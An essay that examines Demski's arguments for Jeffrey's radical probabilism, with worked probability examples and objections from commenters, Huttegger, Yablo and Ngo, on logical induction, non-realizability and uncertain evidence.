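A dogmatic probabilist could reply that each division is a small experiment. Before dividing by 7, you can plan to set your probability to 0 if it divides exactly and to about 48% if it doesn't. As with any experiment, you don't know the result in advance, but the plan is rigid. So an unfinished calculation justifies a fluid update only if the agent also can't say beforehand what it would conclude from each possible result.

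In Demski's examples, someone might plan today to believe they were hallucinating if a UFO landed in the yard and little green men came out. But asked how they would react to a convincing proof that P = NP (a famous open problem about which puzzles computers can solve quickly), they might say only that they would have to think about it carefully, because they haven't yet worked out what that evidence would mean.

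Much of the essay is a dialogue between an imagined Jeffrey and a Bayesian, who objects that any formula for updating is predictable and so must be rigid. Demski answers, in his own voice, that an agent can know its updating rule without knowing the rule's output until it has run the rule. The logical induction algorithm, for example, is a fixed program, but a reasoner can't in general work out tomorrow's prices without doing the computation that produces them.

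Demski says he can hardly imagine being interested in the view without this motive, and is amazed that Jeffrey came to it for other reasons. This slightly underrates Jeffrey, given his work on Newton and the tides.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The essay's second argument comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so it is smaller than that world and can't hold a complete, detailed model of it. Yet many guarantees for conditionalization assume realizability, meaning that the true hypothesis has positive probability from the start. Without that assumption, an agent's credences can oscillate forever, its probabilities can be badly calibrated, and its estimates of averages and causes can be wrong.

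*Radical Probabilism* illustrates the swinging with a coin. The agent considers two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3, and gives each a credence of 1/2. In fact the coin is fair. Every head doubles the agent's odds on 2/3 and every tail halves them. If d is the number of heads so far minus the number of tails, the credence in 2/3 is

2ᵈ / (2ᵈ + 1)

With a fair coin, d returns to 0 infinitely often (with probability 1). Each time, the agent's credence is back at 1/2, and the next flip moves it to 2/3 or 1/3, so it never settles. Because d also reaches 10 and −10 infinitely often, the agent will keep alternating between being 99.9% sure that the chance of heads is 2/3 and being 99.9% sure that it is 1/3.

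Conditionalizing still guarantees, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, that an agent never does much worse than any of its hypotheses. Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits whenever something happens to which it gave credence p. In this case the agent's total penalty is never more than one bit above that of the better hypothesis. But both hypotheses are bad. Over 1,000 flips, the agent's total penalty will be about 1,073 bits on average, while someone who said "50%" every time would have a total of 1,000. The agent could match that by ignoring the evidence and leaving both hypotheses at 1/2.

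A trader could also profit from the swings by buying a ticket on the 2/3 hypothesis at 33 cents whenever d is −1 and selling it at 67 cents when d reaches 1. The trader never risks more than 33 cents at a time, and the total profit has no limit, so the agent fails the logical induction criterion.

The agent's endless swings don't necessarily open it to a Dutch book in the ordinary sense. It conditionalizes and gives the swings probability 0, so coherence over time permits them. Demski writes that radical probabilism demands convergence even without realizability, but he notes that his proof is for logical induction. This caveat is important because Jeffrey's view requires only coherence over time.

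### The imagined Bayesian's replies

The Bayesian in the dialogue first replies that the prior gave a fair coin probability 0, so it doesn't matter how the method behaves if the coin is fair. The imagined Jeffrey answers that a method should work in the real world, and that the real world is too big to be among anyone's hypotheses. Physicists may one day write down the true laws, but nobody could use those laws to compute what they are about to see. Even ideal agents would have trouble if two of them played rock-paper-scissors, because each would be trying to predict the other and then do something the other didn't expect.

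The rock-paper-scissors argument proves less than it seems to. *Embedded Agency* itself describes a way out using "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about machines that can consult the same device, and answer at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) used them to construct idealized agents that predict their own actions as part of the world and still give the true world positive probability. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a class of strategies for game players with the same property. Some of the oracles it relies on are limit-computable, meaning a program can keep revising its answers until they are right, though there may be no way to tell when that has happened.

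So being part of the world doesn't by itself rule out realizability. Limited computing power is the bigger obstacle, and Demski and Garrabrant come close to saying so. They allow that a small agent might know the true physics and starting conditions of its universe but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Such an agent has the true hypothesis but can't tell what it predicts, so it can't tell how much an observation supports it. The second argument therefore depends largely on the first.

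The Bayesian's next, better reply is that the prior doesn't have to contain the whole truth, as long as it contains a best hypothesis for the agent to converge on. Adding "the coin is fair" would fix the example, and Laplace's rule of succession works for a coin of any bias. After h heads in n flips, the rule gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip.

The imagined Jeffrey responds with a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, with each run five times as long as the last. Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of 86% after the first run, 19% after the second and 83% after the third, and the estimate keeps swinging between about 5/6 and 1/6 forever. The Bayesian can add hypotheses about runs, but the critic can then look for another awkward sequence. Demski says he isn't sure who would win this game.

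### True theorems that mislead

A sharper result exists for mathematics, and it bears on the suggestion that an agent could treat each finished calculation as evidence and conditionalize on it. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, an earlier post by Demski, considers an agent whose credences can be computed by a program, respect "and", "or" and "not", and give every theorem of arithmetic a probability above zero. In the version due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, someone who tells this agent only proved theorems can push its credence in an open question as low or as high as they like.

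The trick needs a theorem t to which the agent gives a credence of at most 1/2, conditional on x. Such a theorem must exist. If every theorem had a conditional credence above 1/2, every disprovable sentence would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then use the agent's credences to sort provable sentences from disprovable ones, which logicians have shown no program can do.

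The troll now proves to the agent that x implies t, which is true because anything implies a theorem. On learning this, the agent eliminates the cases in which x is true and t is false, which make up at least half of its credence in x. It eliminates none of the cases in which x is false, so the odds on x fall by at least half. An agent that started at 50% drops to 33% or lower, and after two more such theorems to 11% or lower. Doing the same with not-x pushes the credence back up. If x is a sentence that nobody will ever prove or disprove, the troll can continue forever.

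Demski compares this to the real case of the axiom of choice, which implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. A person who learns of this implication may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. But the agent has no defence against a long series of such implications, and it might accidentally choose a misleading series for itself.

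*Radical Probabilism* cites the result as showing that no computable prior is sure to converge when the observations are rich enough, and warns that the theorem has many caveats. The largest is Sam Eisenstat's construction, which Demski had already described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Eisenstat's agent assumes that the true sentences it observes are drawn at random with fixed probabilities, skipping any that contradict earlier ones. It conditionalizes on each sentence's truth and on its having come next. If x has a 1% chance of coming up on the first draw, the agent's credence in x can never fall below 1% while x remains open. Eisenstat's prior is computable, and its credences converge whatever order the theorems come in.

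A dogmatic probabilist can therefore escape the theorem, but the solution has drawbacks. The drawing probabilities add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a 1% chance or more of being drawn. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out that a troll can still move the credence in nearly all the others almost all the way from 0 to 1. The agent also always expects the next theorem to be a fresh random draw, however one-sided the previous ones have been. Demski guesses that any prior that guarantees convergence will be either "really dumb, or uncomputable".

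### Observation and inference

Demski also argues against Dogmatism of Perception. The imagined Bayesian, looking at a cloth in dim light, is 80% confident that it is red and insists that some fully certain observation must lie behind the 80%. The imagined Jeffrey asks what that observation is. It can't be the light hitting the eye, because nobody has detailed knowledge of that. It can't be the response of individual cells in the retina either, because the retina sharpens contrast and colour before sending anything to the brain. The optic nerve is noisy, and the brain processes the signal further before the rest of vision can use it, so each stage passes only a guess to the next.

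This is a reasonable account of brains, but the Bayesian objects that it describes human fallibility rather than ideal rationality, and that nobody would deliberately design an artificial intelligence to have uncertain observations. The imagined Jeffrey replies that the theory merely leaves out an unnecessary assumption. This reply defends allowing uncertain observations, but it gives a designer no reason to use them.

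Demski acknowledges that Jeffrey "doesn't exactly give us a way to handle that problem" and only offers an abstraction that fits the facts less awkwardly. He compares beliefs in Jeffrey's picture to a particle jostled in a fluid. The theory describes how the particle moves but does not explain the fluid. Logical induction fills that gap, though its market simply accepts the listed theorems as true.

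### The pill

Under radical probabilism, almost any change of belief can be rational, but Demski denies that taking a pill that scrambles your beliefs is therefore as good as thinking hard for a week. A radical probabilist trusts the results of what Demski calls a "virtuous epistemic process", and the pill interrupts that process.

Suppose your credence in H is 0.3. If you learned that a week of careful thought would bring you to 0.9, you would have good reason to move to 0.9 now, but you would not move if you learned that a pill would bring you there. This is van Fraassen's Reflection limited to future credences that you have reason to trust. Demski notes that logical induction weakens even that condition, but he sets the complication aside. The same reasoning applies to other people's beliefs. Two perfectly rational agents may not trust each other, so it might be irrational for one to wake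 up with the other's beliefs, even though nothing is wrong with those beliefs in themselves.

The betting arguments don't show which changes of belief deserve trust. If you know that someone will slip you the pill tonight, it is still sensible to keep your credence in H at 0.3 today. But a bookmaker who also knows can buy a ticket on H from you for 30 cents and sell it back to you tomorrow for 90. You lose 60 cents whatever happens, though your credence today was reasonable. The distinction has to come from elsewhere, and Demski admits that people can't fully specify their own thinking or say exactly what would count as continuing it rather than disrupting it.

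### The Bayesian Law

*The Bayesian Tyrant* is about a king who sets up a betting market to advise him. A man called the Fool keeps winning, at first by arbitrage, comparing the market's odds with those at a local tavern and betting on the difference. When the king bans gambling elsewhere, the Fool starts keeping calibration charts. He has noticed, for example, that events priced at 90% in the market happen only about 85% of the time, so he bets against them.

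The king is disgusted that anyone can profit without bringing in new information. He decrees the Bayesian Law, which requires all traders to register their probabilities in advance and change them only by Bayes' rule. Most of them leave. The Fool stays and registers probabilities that depend on numbers posted on a tree, which turn out to be odds compiled in secret by the gamblers the law has driven out. When the king has them arrested, the guards join the rebels and he loses his throne.

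Demski explains that the arbitrage in his allegory stands for bringing different reasoners into agreement, though he concedes that this doesn't quite happen in logical induction. The charts stand for calibration, which logical induction guarantees but Bayes' rule doesn't. The Bayesian Law stands for requiring every hypothesis an agent considers to update by Bayes' rule.

Demski thinks this requirement is a mistake, even for an agent that uses Bayes' rule to weigh its hypotheses against one another. The agent needs only the probability each hypothesis gave to what happened, regardless of how the hypothesis arrived at it. Suppose one hypothesis gives 50% to the right answer on each of ten mathematical questions, and another, which keeps calculating and revising between questions, gives 80%. If they began with equal weight, the second will end up with 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, times the weight of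 the first.

Demski sees no reason to expect hypotheses that follow Bayes' rule to win in the long run where logical uncertainty matters, because a hypothesis that doesn't follow it can improve through further computation, without new evidence. He doesn't prove that such hypotheses will win. His practical point is that an agent that allows both kinds can find out which does better, whereas the king's law excluded from the start any that break the rule.

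### Bayes' rule on average

Demski doesn't offer a practical method. *Radical Probabilism* opens by listing what a finished theory might provide, including a new version of information theory and a successor to Bayesian networks, and he says he has none of them. At the talk he added that he couldn't summarize the constraints on rational change in any neat rule.

Demski mostly asks people to notice what they already do. After a run of surprises, someone might trust a model less without having a better one to replace it. Pace suggested at the talk that this moves probability to "I do not have a good hypothesis here yet". Demski asked how Bayes' rule could produce that shift, since such a hypothesis makes no predictions and so can't gain probability by predicting the surprises.

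Demski does not allow predictable departures from Bayes' rule. If you are going to find out whether E is true, your present credence in H given E should equal the average credence in H that you expect to have if E turns out true. Thinking it over may take your credence above or below that figure, but the expected difference should be zero. Demski gives no proof of this condition and says it may need further assumptions, depending on how one makes radical probabilism precise.

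## Objections and replies, 2020 to 2026

Most direct criticism of Demski's case came in reader comments on his posts, and he answered much of it. Philosophers also kept working on Jeffrey's problem, and two of their papers bear on the same disputes.

### Evidence that nobody stated

One commenter on the 2020 essay argued that Demski had made the Bayesian's position look weaker than it is. Suppose a neighbour calls to say your burglar alarm has gone off. She may be mistaken, so you don't become certain about the alarm, and Pearl would treat the call as virtual evidence. But you are certain she called, so you can add the call to your model as an ordinary event and conditionalize on it.

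Suppose your credence in a burglary is 1%, and the alarm goes off in 95% of burglaries and on 1% of other days. Your neighbour has a 40% chance of calling if the alarm has gone off and a 10% chance if it hasn't. The probability of a call is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.385 if there was a burglary and 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.103 if there wasn't. Conditionalizing on the call raises your credence in a burglary to about 3.6%. Pearl's method gives the same answer using only the 4:1 ratio of the neighbour's two chances of calling. If she adds that she is 99% sure the alarm went off, you needn't adopt odds of 99:1, since you may know that she is usually overconfident.

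Demski replied that the Bayesian must then model everything that could go wrong between the alarm and the listener. The commenter thought this was only one more source of error to estimate, which seems right for cases like the alarm.

Diaconis and Zabell's theorem extends the objection to cases in which nobody can say what the evidence was. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, gives their exact condition. Some larger set of propositions lets you reach the new credences by conditionalizing if and only if there is a fixed number B such that, for every possibility w,

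new(w) ≤ B × old(w)

Conditionalizing on a proposition with credence q can't multiply any credence by more than 1/q, so it can produce a change only if the ratio of new to old credences has an upper limit. With finitely many possibilities, this condition fails only if some credence rises from zero. With infinitely many, it can fail even if every credence starts above zero. Suppose your credence that a number is n goes from 2/3ⁿ to 1/2ⁿ for every positive integer n. The ratio of new to old credence grows without limit as n increases, so conditionalizing on evidence couldn't produce this change.

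Conditionalizing on an invented proposition easily reproduces the belief change in Jeffrey's candlelight example. The proposition has probability 1 if the cloth is green, 20/56 if it is blue and 3/56 if it is violet. Its prior credence is 3/7, and conditionalizing on it gives exactly Jeffrey's credences of 0.70 for green, 0.25 for blue and 0.05 for violet.

Those fractions, however, come from the new credences. Demski replies that this reverses the usual order. Normally a Bayesian identifies what they have learned, looks up how probable it was under each hypothesis, and calculates the new credences. Here they need the new credences first, so they can use Bayes' rule to describe the change but not to calculate it.

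His best example is logical induction, which finds each day's prices by looking for a fixed point that balances all the traders. There may be several such points, so the hidden evidence would have to include which one the market reached, and would therefore already contain that day's prices.

Huttegger, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, adds a test for a whole range of possible changes. He proves that you can represent them together, as learning which member of a partition is true, exactly when your old credences are a weighted average of the possible new ones. Suppose your credence in H is 0.7 and you will move to either 0.5 or 0.6. Each move passes the Diaconis–Zabell test on its own, but the pair fails Huttegger's test because no weighted average of 0.5 and 0.6 is 0.7. If the possible new credences were 0.8 and 0.4, weights of 3/4 and 1/4 would work, and those weights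 would be your old credences in the two members of the partition. With more than one proposition at stake, the same weights must work for all of them.

This resembles the martingale condition, but it doesn't require the agent to have any opinion about its own future credences. Huttegger regards it as necessary for genuine learning. It isn't sufficient, and he gives an example with two possible states of belief, in each of which the agent is 90% sure that it is in the other. A suitable prior is an average of the two, so the change satisfies the condition, though both states are plainly defective. A pill that might move your credence from 0.3 to 0.9 or to 0 would also satisfy it, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3.

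David Lewis thought that an ideal agent would always have a proposition to conditionalize on, and that Jeffrey's advice was for fallible people. Huttegger's theorem narrows this disagreement, since anyone who updates by Jeffrey's rule and meets Huttegger's condition has an imaginary counterpart who conditionalizes. Lewis's objection therefore succeeds as a claim about how we can describe belief change. It often succeeds as practical advice, but not for a person who can't state the evidence, because that person can't use the counterpart's calculation.

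### Where the guarantees come from

In *Reflective Bayesianism* (2021), Demski argues that an agent that updates by Bayes' rule need not approve of doing so. If a task involves factoring large numbers, the agent can trust a factoring program's probabilities more than its own, even without knowing what they are. It would then want to replace its own beliefs with the program's.

To rule out such preferences, the agent would need a further belief, for example that thinking alone never yields information or that one of its hypotheses is the best. In Demski's fair coin example, no hypothesis is best, and the agent would do better to depart from Bayes' rule.

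A commenter called Bunthut objected that dropping assumptions wasn't enough to guarantee convergence and calibration. Demski had said that radical probabilism guarantees them, unlike the orthodox theory, but had also presented it as a generalization of that theory. Bunthut asked how both claims could be true. A more permissive theory allows every agent that the stricter one allows, so anything it guarantees for all its agents must already hold for the orthodox ones.

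Demski accepted the point. He said he should have called radical probabilism "mostly a generalization", and that by avoiding technicalities he had moved between several versions of it without saying so.

The fair coin example shows where the versions differ. The agent with two hypotheses is certain that its credence will settle. It assigns a probability of less than one in 10²⁷ to heads and tails being exactly equal after 1,000 flips, though the probability with a fair coin is about 2.5%.

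This agent is coherent over time but doesn't satisfy the logical induction criterion. Bunthut was therefore right that Jeffrey's view doesn't guarantee that credences actually settle. Logical induction does guarantee this, because it adds a requirement that some conditionalizers don't meet.

Bunthut also doubted that Dutch books contribute anything substantial. A fair bookmaker must not know more than the agent could have known, so the argument needs an account of what the agent could have known. Logical induction counts only traders with efficient strategies, and Bunthut thought this standard seems reasonable only because we already have an algorithm that meets it. If so, one could have looked for the algorithm directly, without the bookmakers.

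Demski replied that the criterion came first, that its inventors conceived it in terms of Dutch books, and that the algorithm followed soon afterwards. He added that the criterion explains why the algorithm has so many good properties, which would otherwise be "a disorganized mess". He acknowledged that many philosophers now prefer to justify rules of belief by their accuracy, and he didn't claim that Dutch books were the only possible foundation.

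This is a good defence of the logical induction criterion. It supports Jeffrey's theory less well, because an agent that avoids guaranteed losses may still lose unlimited amounts to a clever trader.

Bunthut's last point concerned Demski's "virtuous epistemic process", the course of thinking whose later results an agent trusts. The argument for the martingale condition uses bets on the agent's future credences, so it needs a way to identify which future credences are the agent's own. If a pill can interrupt the process, a credence isn't the agent's own just because the same brain holds it tomorrow.

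Demski thought logical induction dealt with this, because the market's future prices are the output of a mathematically defined program. Bunthut replied that the market doesn't identify that program as itself. It learns to rely on the program's results, much as it might learn to rely on another reasoner's. Demski agreed that this was a philosophical problem but thought it safe to set aside for now.

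He had told another commenter that a logical inductor doesn't trust whatever its computer outputs tomorrow, since a cosmic ray might corrupt the machine. That is sensible, but a physical reasoner must still work out whether tomorrow's output comes from the program or from a fault. This is harder for people, because they have no program to compare themselves with.

### A rule for changes that are not rigid

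Another complaint is that radical probabilism gives no rule for fluid updates, in which an agent's conditional credences change. The Lewis–Teller argument seems to exclude such a rule, since a bookmaker who knows how those credences will change can make money from the agent. But in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Yablo (2026) proposes one, which he calls active conditioning.

Yablo, a philosopher at MIT, thinks that how we learn something often tells us how it came to be true. Suppose Al and Betty each toss a coin, and you learn that at least one landed heads. If you learn this from a sign that says only that, your credence that both landed heads should rise from 1/4 to 1/3, as conditionalization says. If instead you see the left-hand coin land heads, without knowing whose it is, while the other is hidden, your credence in two heads should be 1/2. You learned that at least one coin landed heads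 in both cases, but in the second your credence in two heads *given* at least one has moved from 1/3 to 1/2, which violates rigidity.

Yablo's rule averages over the things that the learning event might have shown you. If M₁, …, Mₙ are the possibilities for everything it showed, then

new(H) = new(M₁) × old(H | M₁) + … + new(Mₙ) × old(H | Mₙ)

Here you have seen either Al's coin or Betty's land heads, and your credence in each possibility is 1/2. In either case the hidden coin has an even chance of heads, so the average of the two chances is 1/2.

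Yablo doesn't discuss Dutch books, but we can test his rule against one. Before the tosses, a bookmaker pays you 33⅓ cents for a ticket worth $1 if both coins land heads. The sale is void if neither coin lands heads. If your credence in two heads goes to 1/2, the bookmaker sells the ticket back to you for 50 cents.

| Left coin | Right coin | Bookmaker's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | +16⅔ cents |
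| Heads | Tails | +16⅔ cents |
| Tails | Heads | −33⅓ cents |
| Tails | Tails | 0 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, and the bookmaker's average gain is zero. When the left coin lands tails and the right one heads, you see the tails, your credence in two heads drops to 0, and the bookmaker holds a worthless ticket.

You escape because you have learned that the left coin landed heads, not just that at least one did. Your credence in two heads given heads on the left coin was 1/2 all along, so moving to 1/2 is ordinary conditionalization on the more specific proposition. If you planned to go to 1/2 whenever at least one coin landed heads, however you found out, the bookmaker could add a side bet and take 12½ cents from you whatever happened.

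The general formula has the same structure. It keeps the old credences conditional on each Mᵢ, so it is rigid over what the event might have shown, but not over the proposition you report having learned. It is Jeffrey's rule with a well-chosen partition, so the betting argument doesn't apply to it. However, it provides no method for making a fluid update, in which the agent couldn't have foreseen its own conclusion.

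Yablo anticipates the reply that the circumstances of learning belong in the evidence. He says there is "nothing definitively wrong" with it, but thinks a full description of the circumstances would often be bafflingly complex, and that nobody could know in advance what each one would imply. With one visible coin, a short sentence is enough, so this isn't a problem. His complaint is fairer in his harder case, where you twice glimpse a coin showing heads, some time apart, and have to judge from its look whether it was the same coin.

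The rule does help with the input problem that Jeffrey left open. To apply Jeffrey's rule to the proposition that Al's coin landed heads, you would have to supply its new credence yourself. Yablo starts from the even chance that the coin you saw was Al's, which is easier to judge. If it was, Al's coin certainly landed heads. If it wasn't, Al's coin is the hidden one and has an even chance of heads. The new credence is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

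Radical probabilism still has no general method people can use to update their beliefs. It could provide one for fluid updates only if the reasoner couldn't predict the results, as in logical induction.

### Evidence as a trader

Demski admitted in 2020 that Jeffrey describes how credences change without explaining what changes them. In 2025 he offered a fuller answer. He suggested treating the judge in a betting market as a trader with unlimited money, rather than as the usual outsider who decides which tickets pay. This judge settles a question by offering to buy every ticket on the true answer for $1.

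A trader can also represent weaker evidence, by pushing a price only part of the way to $1 or by having a limited sum to spend. In the candlelight case, the glance could be a trader who buys tickets on green until they cost 70 cents. A second identical glance would have no effect, which avoids Garber's objection to Field. But a second, independent witness who also pushed the price to 70 cents would have no effect either, even though their agreement should count as further evidence. Someone still has to decide how each source of evidence should trade.

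Demski holds that evidence and prediction differ only in degree. Some traders spend money to make prices reflect what they perceive, others speculate on how prices will change, and many do some of both. A trader who buys simple sentences because they are often true is making a prediction, but is also giving other traders a reason to take those sentences seriously. Demski calls anything that can serve as both evidence and prediction a "judgement".

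A participant with unlimited money doesn't ruin the market if they never change their mind. The deductive process in logical induction sets the price of each sentence it settles to $1 or $0 and keeps it there, so it only moves money from the traders who were wrong to those who were right. A trader who always keeps the price of some sentence at 5 cents or more also does no harm if no one else has unlimited money. But if the deductive process has unlimited money too and disproves that sentence, it will keep pushing the price to $0 while the trader keeps pushing it back to at least 5 cents.

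This explains how uncertain evidence could act on beliefs, but it turns the question of where updates come from into the question of which sources deserve the money, and it doesn't answer that. Demski says we give the deductive process its special position because we trust it, and he calls this a subjective view from outside the system.

Demski applies the same view to philosophy, where an intuition is evidence for or against a theory but may give way to other intuitions. A commenter objected that philosophical conclusions are then supported only by the intuitions one started with. Mathematics has proofs to settle disputes, but in ethics or decision theory, people with different starting intuitions might each reason well and never agree, even if the question has an objective answer.

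Demski's own account of logical inductors supports this worry. He had said earlier, relying on an unpublished theorem, that two inductors should come to trust each other on matters where they get enough feedback. But he saw no reason for one to trust the other on sentences that can't be proved or disproved, however long the other had been running. The two inductors' prices for such a sentence will each converge, but not necessarily to the same value.

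That result would hardly have troubled Jeffrey, who never claimed that rational people would agree. It is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes a theory of good reasoning will settle philosophical disputes. Demski wants to use the theory to train AI systems on questions where human feedback is unreliable, and there the choice of which judgements to trust would matter a great deal.

### Propositions and models

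Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, rejects something that Jeffrey and his opponents share. Ngo, in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, divides Bayesianism into five claims:

1. We should reason with propositions that are either true or false.
2. We should give each proposition a credence.
3. Credences are subjective degrees of belief.
4. At any one time, credences obey the laws of probability.
5. Credences change by Bayes' rule.

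He says that radical probabilism keeps the first four and gives up the fifth, while logical induction already departs from the fourth. He also says that radical probabilism requires each credence to converge, because otherwise the agent is open to a Dutch book. The two-hypothesis agent shows that this is true only of the version based on logical induction.

Ngo objects to the first claim, so his objection applies to radical probabilism as much as to conditionalization. He thinks most of what we believe is only roughly true. For example, "the Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it implies that every point on the Earth's surface is exactly the same distance from its centre, which sounds absurd because there are mountains. Ngo would have us reason with whole models, such as the spherical Earth, and ask how close each comes to the truth. He thinks that science consists mostly of building such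 models, and that Bayesianism provides almost no guidance on how to build them.

Ngo admits that he can't define degrees of truth. The most promising approach he mentions is to measure a model's truth by the money a trader earns in logical induction, but he notes that traders can act strategically towards one another in ways that models don't. A commenter replied that the error in "the shop is 500 metres away" is a number of metres, not a degree of falsehood, and that a Bayesian can treat what a speaker meant as one more uncertain quantity. This reply deals with many of Ngo's examples about language, but it doesn't explain where new models come from. Neither Jeffrey nor Demski claims to have a method for inventing them.

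In an earlier essay, *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo argues that an ideal Bayesian isn't an improved version of a human thinker. It would have to simulate every possible universe, which is a different activity from thinking, so he doesn't expect studying it to teach us much about thinking. In a footnote, he says similar arguments probably apply to logical inductors, though he is less confident about that.

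Ngo's objections apply to the published algorithm, which tests lists of prices by brute force. They have less force against the idea of judging a reasoner by whether limited opponents can exploit it, since a reasoner can meet that standard without simulating a universe. They apply even less to Jeffrey's own theory, because he built it around people who can't say exactly what they saw.
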